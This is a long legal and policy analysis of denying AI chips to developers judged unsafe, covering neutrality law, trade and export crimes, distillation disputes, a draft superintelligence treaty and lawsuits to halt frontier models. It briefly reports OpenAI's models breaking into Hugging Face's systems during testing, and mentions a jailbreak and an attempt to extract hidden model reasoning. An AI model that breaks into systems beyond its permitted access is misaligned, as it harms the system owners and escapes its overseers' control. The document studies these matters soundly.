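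Robert Jackson, the US attorney general, relied on the Pact in March 1941, when the United States was arming Britain but had not entered the war. He argued in *Address of Robert H. Jackson, Attorney General of the United States* (1941) that impartiality had made sense only while the law treated every war as legal. Because Germany and Italy had broken the Pact, he argued, they could not demand equal treatment from other states. He thought the Pact allowed other states to discriminate against an aggressor but did not require them to.

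Jackson admitted that, although he thought most international lawyers would accept discrimination against an aggressor identified by a method it had agreed to, no such method was available. He replied that communities do rough justice long before they have courts, and that this aggression was too flagrant to doubt. That was a good answer about Germany in 1941, but it is much less useful when the facts are in dispute, as they usually are when officials accuse an AI developer.

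### What the critics say

The historian Mulder argues in *Neutrality, Sanctions, and Outcasting* that Hathaway and Shapiro are unfair to neutrality. For small countries such as Denmark and Switzerland, neutrality was mainly a right to stay out of other countries' wars, and it protected them from invasion and hunger. He also points out that economic sanctions against aggressors entered international law with the League of Nations Covenant of 1919, nine years before the Kellogg-Briand Pact.

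The second point matters less for AI, because the Covenant was also a shared rule. But the states that made these rules did not agree on how to apply them. According to the essay *Outlawry and its History*, states in the 1920s did not substantively define "aggression" or "self-defence", and governments later justified many wars as self-defence. A treaty against "unsafe AI" that did not define the term would probably cause the same problem.

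Lawyers still disagree about how much of the old duty survives. *“Strict” versus “Qualified” Neutrality*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, describes two camps. One would apply the neutrality rules equally to both sides unless the United Nations has acted. The other allows outsiders to favour the victim of clear-cut aggression, such as Russia's attack on Ukraine. The institute's *Providing Arms and Materiel to Ukraine* mentions a third position, that the UN Charter has replaced the neutrality rules altogether.

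This dispute affects some chip exports. Western governments withhold advanced chips from Russia while they arm Ukraine. On the strict view, a neutral state may not do this without UN backing, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. On the other two views, it may. State practice has moved towards allowing this. The Lieber Institute's *The Future Law of Neutrality* cites as evidence the US Lend-Lease Act of 1941 and a similar US act for Ukraine in 2022.

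### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Kellogg–Briand Pact prohibited war, but no treaty prohibits building powerful AI. Moonshot broke no international rule when it trained Kimi K3, however poor the model's safeguards were. A developer that buys smuggled Nvidia chips may break American law, but the United States made that law alone, and a court in Beijing has no reason to treat it as binding on everyone.

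A company is also not a belligerent. Neutral states owed impartiality to belligerents because states had a right to wage war. Zhipu never had a comparable right against the United States, so the United States has no duty of impartiality toward Zhipu that a new rule would need to remove.

A shared rule would be useful for other reasons. It could justify a state in breaking a promise, such as a trade commitment. It would give other governments a reason besides American pressure to join the refusal. And a state could then accuse the developer of breaking a rule that the developer's own government had accepted.

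### What a state may refuse in peacetime

The leading case on economic pressure is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then imposed a complete trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures were unlawful intervention in its affairs.

The court held that intervention is unlawful when one state coerces another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Under this test, American support for the Contra rebels was unlawful, but the economic measures were not. A state may end its trade with another when it likes, unless a treaty or other specific obligation prevents it.

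The United States lost over the embargo anyway, because it had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua in 1956. The treaty's security exception covered only "necessary" measures, without the words "which it considers" that give governments so much freedom under the WTO's exception. The judges therefore decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary, and found that it was not.

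If a complete trade embargo is not unlawful intervention, as the court found in *Nicaragua*, refusing chips to one laboratory can hardly be. But that case concerned the United States' own trade. When the United States tells a Malaysian data centre to stop serving a Beijing developer, it does more than decline to trade, and the judgment does not settle whether it may do so.

### When a state may break a promise in response

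A state that has promised to trade may sometimes suspend that promise as a "countermeasure", an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted because it responds to another state's earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at getting the other state to comply, and it must end once that state does.

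States may take countermeasures only in response to another state's breach of international law, which makes them hard to use against a developer. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary Canadian developer, trains a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Canada is not normally responsible for what a private company does, unless the company acts on Canada's instructions or under its control. Even if Canada were responsible, training the model breaches no international obligation, so the United States would have no grounds for countermeasures.

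The position would change if Larkspur's models were attacking American hospitals and Canada knew but did nothing. States must not knowingly let others use their territory to injure another state, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 in a case about mines in Albanian waters. The United States could then argue that Canada had broken this duty, and suspend a duty of its own until Canada acted. Withholding chips would be a fairly suitable measure because the United States could resume deliveries, although Larkspur would not recover the lost time.

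It is less clear whether an uninjured state, such as Japan, could also suspend its promises to Canada. The Commission left this question open in 2001. Supporters of allowing it can point to states that have frozen the assets of governments that attacked a third country. Critics fear that any state could then decide for itself who is at fault in a dispute that doesn't involve it.

### The dispute over "unilateral coercive measures"

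Many governments want the law to restrict economic pressure more than *Nicaragua* suggests it does. The UN General Assembly regularly passes resolutions condemning "unilateral coercive measures", which supporters of the resolutions usually take to mean sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. The United States and European Union members vote against these resolutions. In 2025 the Assembly made 4 December an international day against such measures.

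General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states. They can be evidence of customary law, but it is hard to claim that a custom exists when the states imposing most of the sanctions have always rejected it. The critics have a stronger argument in a declaration that the Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, which condemns using economic measures to make another state give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Few people claim that all economic pressure is lawful, and the disagreement is about when it becomes coercion.

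Withholding chips to keep a rival's army weaker is probably not coercion in this sense, because it does not require the rival to decide anything. If the United States offered to supply Chinese laboratories on the condition that China change its industrial policy, the argument that this was coercion would be stronger, though *Nicaragua* would still be an obstacle.

### How other regimes treat outsiders

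Several agreements on dangerous goods treat some buyers worse than others under a rule that most states have accepted. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe how members enforce many such agreements by "outcasting", which means excluding a violator from the benefits of cooperation rather than using force.

| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | How to get back in |
|---|---|---|---|
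| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a state to the Security Council | Inspections, and intelligence from members | Correct the breach and satisfy the inspectors |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Each supplier government, under guidelines adopted by consensus | Whether the buyer accepts inspection of all its nuclear facilities | Accept inspection, or get an exemption from the whole group |
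| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Each government, for parties under its own laws | Whatever its own law requires | Whatever its own law provides |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty itself for non-members; the members' conference for violators | Membership; inspectors' findings | Join; complete the steps the conference has set |
| Montreal Protocol | The treaty itself for non-members; the members' meeting for violators | Membership; data on production and trade | Join, or show compliance from outside; return to compliance |

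The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967, and bars all other members from having them. The other members accepted this in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. Suppliers may sell them nuclear material only if inspectors can check how they use it.

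The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting governments, is stricter about inspections but made a large exception in 2008. It allowed nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty and had built nuclear weapons. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to continue its pause in testing. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and has not received it. Pakistan's record of leaking nuclear technology may justify some of the difference, but the United States also wanted India as a partner, and states can give their partners better terms even under an agreed rule.

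Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, is closer to the case of a developer because it concerns private parties. It requires all UN members, including those that had not joined the weapons treaties, to prohibit private parties from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control exports of related materials. But the Council did not draw up a list of companies, and the committee that monitors the resolution reviews national laws, not individual firms.

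Canada must therefore already prohibit a company from deliberately helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The resolution does not mention AI, and it does not clearly apply to a company whose weak safeguards let terrorists get such help. The Council could adopt a similar resolution on dangerous AI, though any of its five permanent members could veto it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with all non-members. An Egyptian company cannot buy certain chemicals from members, however peaceful its business, because Egypt has not joined. The convention treats members accused of cheating more individually. In 2021, after investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, the members' conference suspended Syria's voting rights and specified what Syria had to do to regain them. By contrast, the US government justified Zhipu's Entity List entry in one sentence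 and has not told the company what it must do to be removed.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is fairer to outsiders. Members may trade the restricted substances only with other members and with non-members that they have found to follow the same limits. Hathaway and Shapiro note that a member that breaks the rules can also lose its trading rights. Exclusion therefore depends on a country's conduct rather than on whether it has signed. No state has brought a WTO case against these restrictions.

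### Why most regimes ask someone to judge first

States rarely join in outcasting over a breach that has not directly harmed them until some agreed body has ruled on it. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that if every state could punish any breach it thought it saw, cooperation might quickly break down. They give one exception, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Customs officers must turn away a protected animal that lacks the right permit, and they can check for the permit without a court. When the members recommend suspending trade with a country that has broken the rules, they withdraw the recommendation as soon as the country complies.

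A limit on training compute could work in much the same way, if inspectors could measure how much was used. Whether a model is dangerous is harder to agree on. Anthropic and the US government, for example, could not agree on how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, even though both had seen it. A rule that denies chips to "dangerous" developers would therefore need an agreed tribunal much more than a rule about the size of training runs.

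Outcasting also works better for strong states. After Antigua won its gambling case against the United States, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but Hathaway and Shapiro report that it had not done so by 2011. More than half its imports came from the United States, so it had a lot to lose. Exclusion does little to a country with few benefits left to lose, such as Myanmar, which was already under heavy sanctions. China has an incentive to build its own chip industry partly because doing so would make the country harder to exclude.

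Mulder doubts that outcasting is as peaceful as its supporters suggest. Hathaway and Shapiro treat the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a success for outcasting, but he replies that Iran also faced the threat of air strikes, the assassination of its scientists and a computer virus that destroyed its centrifuges. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s came alongside missile strikes and contributed to mass civilian deaths. His examples are a reason to look closely at what a proposed agreement allows when exclusion fails.

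### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed proposal for a shared rule, a 15-article draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods could kill everyone.

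Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Only members may own chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

Nobody can test whether a model meets that definition before it is built, so Article IV limits the size of training runs. It prohibits runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². On the authors' assumptions about chip performance, Larkspur's 800 chips would reach the upper limit in about 15 days. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took roughly four times as many operations as that limit allows.

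Under Article II, anyone who breaks these limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors would need to prove the size of the training run but not the developer's intentions. This makes the rule far easier to apply than the American one, under which officials decide whether a developer's activities are contrary to national interests. The presumption would also apply to a company training a large model for hospitals, unless the agreement's technical body had granted an exemption, which Article IV allows for medical technology.

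Article V would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, but Article VII would give inspectors continuous access. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

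Under Article VI, members' requests to buy AI chips would get a presumption of approval, while requests from non-members and companies based in them would face a presumption of denial. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most of the AI developers on its Entity List, but here it would apply to a whole country. If Canada joined, Larkspur could buy chips easily but could not train anything above the limit. Otherwise, it could not normally buy chips, even for small and harmless models. The draft lacks the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that follow the rules, although the paper suggests a special arrangement for Taiwan.

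Developers in non-member countries could still rent chips inside member countries, because inspectors would monitor those chips. The American rule of November 2026 limits rentals abroad partly because no such inspectors exist. The authors mention a ban on renting as a possible further step.

### Who would judge the United States and China?

Article III creates an Executive Council that decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Article X lets the Council order an inspection of a suspected site, which the host country must open within 24 hours. Article XI lets it find that a member has broken the agreement, and then demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions.

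As the draft is worded, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, while other countries could face both without having a vote. Article XIV also lets the Council amend the agreement on its own, so Canada might later be bound by limits it never accepted.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement will work without the two leading AI powers, and that the Council can admit more members. They would also require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run above the lower limit, and would let each country run its own intelligence operations. These checks would help the two powers watch each other but would give Canada little protection against either.

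The last check is force. Article XII allows a member to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member must use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate and stop when the threat has gone. It acts on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Non-members can be targets too.

A treaty cannot make such an attack on a non-member lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The authors argue that self-defence may require acting before superintelligence exists. Many states reject force used before an attack is at least imminent, and it would be hard to describe a long training run as an imminent attack. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but Canada would not have made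 that promise if it had stayed out of the treaty.

Leaving would also be difficult. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep its nuclear facilities. North Korea left that treaty and later tested nuclear weapons, which is a good reason for a stricter rule. However, the draft does not specify how a state joins or when sanctions under Article XI must end.

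### What the draft would change

Today the United States can refuse chips to a Chinese laboratory while an American rival trains a larger model. Under the draft, both developers would face the same training limit, and both governments would have agreed to it. Members would then discriminate against violators and non-members, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council applied the rule evenly, a member whose developer broke the limit could not complain of unequal treatment.

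A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so non-members would keep their current rights. Canada, for example, could still bring a claim under trade law if members refused it chips. A Security Council resolution could close this gap. Without one, the draft would strengthen the moral and political case against a non-member more than the legal case.

One objection is that training size is a poor measure of danger. The authors say they would rather regulate what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Other proposals set different limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, ten times higher, which an expert panel would revise regularly.

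Any such number also becomes outdated, which is not a problem for ivory permits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Article VIII of their proposal would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, but compliance would be much harder to verify than the number of chips.

Others worry that chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers would help authoritarian governments. The paper accepts that they could, but argues that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument depends on superintelligence being fairly near, and someone who doubts that will find the risk of aiding such governments much too high. The paper also concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist,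 and suggests starting with hotlines and information exchanges between the US and China.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

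The promise to share warnings could produce useful evidence, but the Call does not identify anyone who would judge it. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when testing is needed, so it would be very hard to prove that a developer had broken its commitments, and a company that refused to sign has not violated any.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Jackson lacked independent oversight in 1941, and the draft agreement lacks it for the United States and China. But the Secretary-General cannot impose a framework, and governments would still have to agree on what it prohibits and whether violators lose access to chips.

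If Larkspur released a dangerous model, other signatories of the Paris Call could remind Canada of its promises. They could also stop selling chips to Larkspur if their trade commitments allowed it, but they could have done that before anyone signed the Call.

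## Is a developer labelled unsafe a criminal?

A developer labelled unsafe is usually not a criminal. A government can list a developer without accusing it of a crime, and being on the list is not an offence. American export prosecutions mainly concern people who ship or broker controlled goods, or lie about them. Officials accuse several Chinese developers of theft, but much of what they describe may be only a breach of contract.

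### Listing and conviction

| | Entity List entry | Conviction for an export crime |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of officials | A jury or judge, unless the defendant pleads guilty |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable cause | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| What they judge | Past or present conduct, or future risk | A particular act and the intent behind it |
| Consequence | Suppliers need licences, which BIS usually refuses | Prison or a fine |
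| How it ends | The committee votes unanimously to remove the entry | The sentence runs out |

An older chip case shows the difference between being convicted and being listed. A jury convicted the engineer Yi-Chi Shih, and a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to export chips to China illegally. According to the Justice Department, BIS had already listed a Chengdu chip company linked to Shih and, on the same day, a Beijing company that had financed his American business. BIS listed both companies without a trial because it did not need one.

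BIS can also act on an accusation that a court has yet to consider. When it added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, it cited a criminal indictment to which Huawei had pleaded not guilty. Such a restriction is not a conviction, though it may be harsh enough for a court to call it punishment.

### Export crimes and their penalties

The Export Control Reform Act makes it a crime to break the export rules willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Attempting or conspiring to break them, or helping someone else do so, is also a crime. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Justice Department cited the 20-year maximum when it charged two Chinese nationals in California over AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Someone who breaks the rules by mistake risks a civil penalty but not prison.

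Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations, but might receive less for cooperating.

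In a much larger case, involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with a sales manager and a contractor. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 2 November. The sales manager is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

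The Justice Department announced a third case in October. Prosecutors accused Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). He faces up to 50 years in prison if convicted on every charge, according to AFP's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

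Actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Prosecutors have only five years to bring a case. In August, two senators proposed extending this to ten because smuggling operations often take longer than that five-year limit to uncover, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

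### When prosecutors could charge a developer

A developer could face a conspiracy charge if it arranges for someone to ship it chips without a required licence and knows this is illegal. The export regulations also forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that someone broke the rules to supply it. A State Department official told a reporter that DeepSeek used shell companies to get restricted chips. If so, DeepSeek might have committed a crime, but the official's allegation is not a criminal charge.

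Receiving smuggled chips does not by itself make a developer a criminal. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the diverted Super Micro servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Even if the servers did reach Alibaba, prosecutors would have to show that someone acting for the company knew about the violation.

An American developer could commit an export crime by supplying a model, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties on this ground. Anthropic would have had to keep its models online and risk prosecution to test its argument that answering a foreigner's question is not an export.

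Dangerous behaviour by a model is harder to prosecute. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which could be a serious crime if a human did it. But the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, carelessness in building the test environment would not count as intent, although Hugging Face might still have a civil claim.

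### Six Chinese firms and the accusation of theft

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) "at an industrial scale". The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the agencies identified which American systems each company had used and for what purposes, such as improving its own models at mathematics.

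The agencies also alleged that the companies bypassed restrictions on who could use the models through grey-market intermediaries, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

China's embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and its foreign ministry called them unfounded. The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. VOA reports that Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation explained the improvements in Kimi K3 and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

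Chinese officials had taken a milder position in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins, so the boundary seems unclear to them too.

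The published numbers support the "critical core" claim better for some companies than for others. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that only 150,000 of these exchanges, about 1%, came from DeepSeek, even though the company makes some of China's most powerful models. On these figures, DeepSeek's use of Claude might have been fairly ordinary, though it may have used other American models more heavily, or Anthropic may have missed some of its accounts.

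American developers distil each other's models too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent and that AI companies generally do this.

### Which laws could reach distillation?

Distillation is not in itself illegal. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of its own larger one, or on someone else's with permission. The dispute is about training on another developer's model outputs without permission, especially after getting access by deception.

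OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a customer who uses them this way may be in breach of contract. An ordinary breach of contract lets the other party sue but is not a crime. Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, there would be no limit to what theft could mean.

Copyright gives the companies little help, because distillation does not copy a model's code and American law does not protect text that an AI wrote without sufficient human authorship. A patent claim also looks weak, since a developer can copy a model's behaviour without using a patented method.

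Trade secrets matter more because stealing them can be a federal crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. But a model's ordinary answers are hard to claim as a trade secret, because a company must make reasonable efforts to keep its secret and anyone with an account can see those answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* presents the opposing argument that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent billions of dollars to produce and offers only through controlled access. Yet a customer who asks the model questions is using the access the owner chose to provide.

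The trade-secret argument would be stronger if a distiller had obtained something that ordinary customers cannot see, such as a model's full private reasoning. There was no evidence of this when Sokhansanj wrote in July. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning, and it linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. If investigators can prove that link and show that the attempt obtained anything secret, a trade-secret case would be much more plausible than in July.

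Hacking law may be the most promising route for prosecutors. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A paying customer who distils a model can make the same argument. A company that returns under false names after Anthropic has blocked it has a weaker defence. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get records from a public website.

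Courts have had few chances to apply these laws to AI. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a medical AI company's claim that a Canadian rival tricked the company's model into revealing secrets. The company alleged trade-secret theft, breach of contract, unauthorised computer access and circumvention of copyright protections. These were civil claims, and criminal charges would need stronger proof.

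None of this depends on whether the distilled model is safe. A distilled copy might lack the original's safeguards, which would be a good reason to worry, but it could also be harmless. Sokhansanj recommends that government testers find out whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities before Congress adopts strict rules.

### A bill to punish distillation without a trial

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which would require the State Department to identify foreign parties that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and publish their names for up to five years. The committee that manages the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add parties caught after the first assessment. The President could also freeze their American property.

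The bill's definition covers getting around access controls and using fraudulent accounts. It also covers training a model on outputs when the owner's terms specifically prohibit this, even if the customer gave its real name and paid in full. Officials could infer the customer's purpose from the number and pattern of its questions.

This gives American companies considerable power over their foreign competitors, because a company could turn an ordinary customer into an "attacker" by changing its terms. Supporters might reply that the terms are public and that officials would still decide whom to list. The first two parts of the definition, which cover evasion and fraud, are much easier to defend. The bill applies only to foreign parties, so OpenAI could not use it against xAI.

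The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already list a developer that distils another company's model if officials consider its conduct contrary to American interests, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such listings in July. The bill would mostly force the committee to vote. A House committee report goes further and recommends referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

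The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, later tried to attach it to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In December, however, Eastland named three chip bills that leaders had agreed to include in the annual defence package, and this one was not among them (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

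Another bill, introduced in October, would give the government's standards institute 180 days to work with companies on a definition of "AI distillation attacks" and voluntary ways to prevent them (The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026)). It would make sense to agree on that definition before punishing anyone for such attacks.

### Making it a crime to build certain AI

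Laws on AI safety usually rely on civil penalties. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its duties on safety plans and incident reports. Some proposals, however, include prison sentences.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making or supplying an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence depends on what the tool is made for, so a developer of a general-purpose model can usually tell that it is not building such a tool.

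A Tennessee bill, as filed in December 2025, was much broader. It would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to simulate a human being. Second-degree murder is in the same class in Tennessee. Almost any good chatbot can comfort a user who has had a bad day, so it is hard to see how a developer could be confident of obeying such a law.

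Proposals about catastrophic risk often base their limits on computing power. In a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended that Congress outlaw training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It also suggested considering prison for people who publish the weights of powerful models. The draft superintelligence agreement also sets compute limits and would leave each member state to enforce them at home.

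A compute limit gives developers fair warning. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, and a law against "dangerous AI" or "superintelligence" might well fail that test. But compute can be a poor measure of guilt, because a developer could go to prison for training a harmless model just above the limit, while another with better methods could legally build a more dangerous one below it.

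Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a law against creating a dangerous model could punish people for a result they did not foresee. A law that required proof of intent to build something dangerous would be fairer but would not cover most careless developers.

Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by borrowing from nuclear law. The US Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to deliberately produce certain nuclear material without a licence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the material would have hurt anyone. Congress could similarly require a licence for very large training runs and punish only people who knowingly trained without one or defied an order to stop. Regulators would still have to decide which runs were too dangerous, but developers would know the decision before anyone risked prison.

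Such a law would have limited reach abroad. The United States could not arrest a developer in Beijing, and China does not extradite its own citizens. Other countries normally extradite only if the conduct is also a crime there. An American ban might therefore stop American developers but do little more to their Chinese competitors than limit where they can safely travel.

### Is a dangerous developer like a pirate?

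Lawyers have long called pirates enemies of all mankind. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try its crew, whatever their nationality. It might seem reasonable to let any state prosecute an AI developer that was endangering everyone, too.

The comparison between a developer labelled unsafe and a pirate is poor, mainly because pirates attack ships in places that no state governs. An AI developer works on the territory of a state that can inspect it, regulate it or shut it down. International law also defines piracy as violence, detention or robbery by a private ship's crew for private ends. Training a large model is not violence, even if the model might later cause a great deal of violence.

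Many leading developers also have their government's encouragement, which makes them more like privateers than pirates. Privateers were private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade, and a valid licence meant they were not pirates. Privateering largely ended because the main European powers agreed in 1856 to give it up, not because they began hanging each other's captains.

The slave trade is another precedent. In 1820 the United States declared slave trading by its citizens piracy, punishable by death. Yet in *The Antelope* (1825), the Supreme Court held that the trade was not piracy under international law, so American courts could not condemn a foreign ship merely for taking part in it. Chief Justice Marshall thought the trade was contrary to natural law, but he did not think one country could outlaw it for others. If that was true of the slave trade, an American statute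 that called reckless AI development piracy would hardly bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

Even suspected pirates get a trial, and a state that seizes a ship for piracy without adequate grounds must compensate the country whose flag the ship flies. But BIS owes Canada or China no compensation if it lists one of their developers by mistake.

### A lawsuit to freeze development

Four American nonprofits are trying to have frontier AI development declared unlawful under existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI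 Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

The suit relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, including unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. As evidence, they cite the July break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. They also rely on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

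This is a civil case, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove a crime or show beyond reasonable doubt that the companies broke the law. They must show that they themselves lost money or property. They claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

Winning the order they want will be harder. The companies' warnings are good evidence that they believe the danger is real, but a business can be dangerous without being unlawful. The judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model is "more capable" when, for instance, it is better at medicine but worse at hacking. The order would bind only these five companies, so their competitors could continue.

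State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court could check fairly easily whether there was outside oversight, but alignment with human values would be very difficult to establish. If a court issued any of these orders, a company that deliberately disobeyed it could be guilty of criminal contempt.

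## Does cutting off compute work, and does it make AI safer?

Cutting off compute has probably slowed Chinese AI developers, by months rather than years. Most of the slowing seems to come from rules that cover all of China, not from listing individual developers. There is little evidence that cutting off compute keeps AI from China's armed forces, and hardly any that it makes developers more careful.

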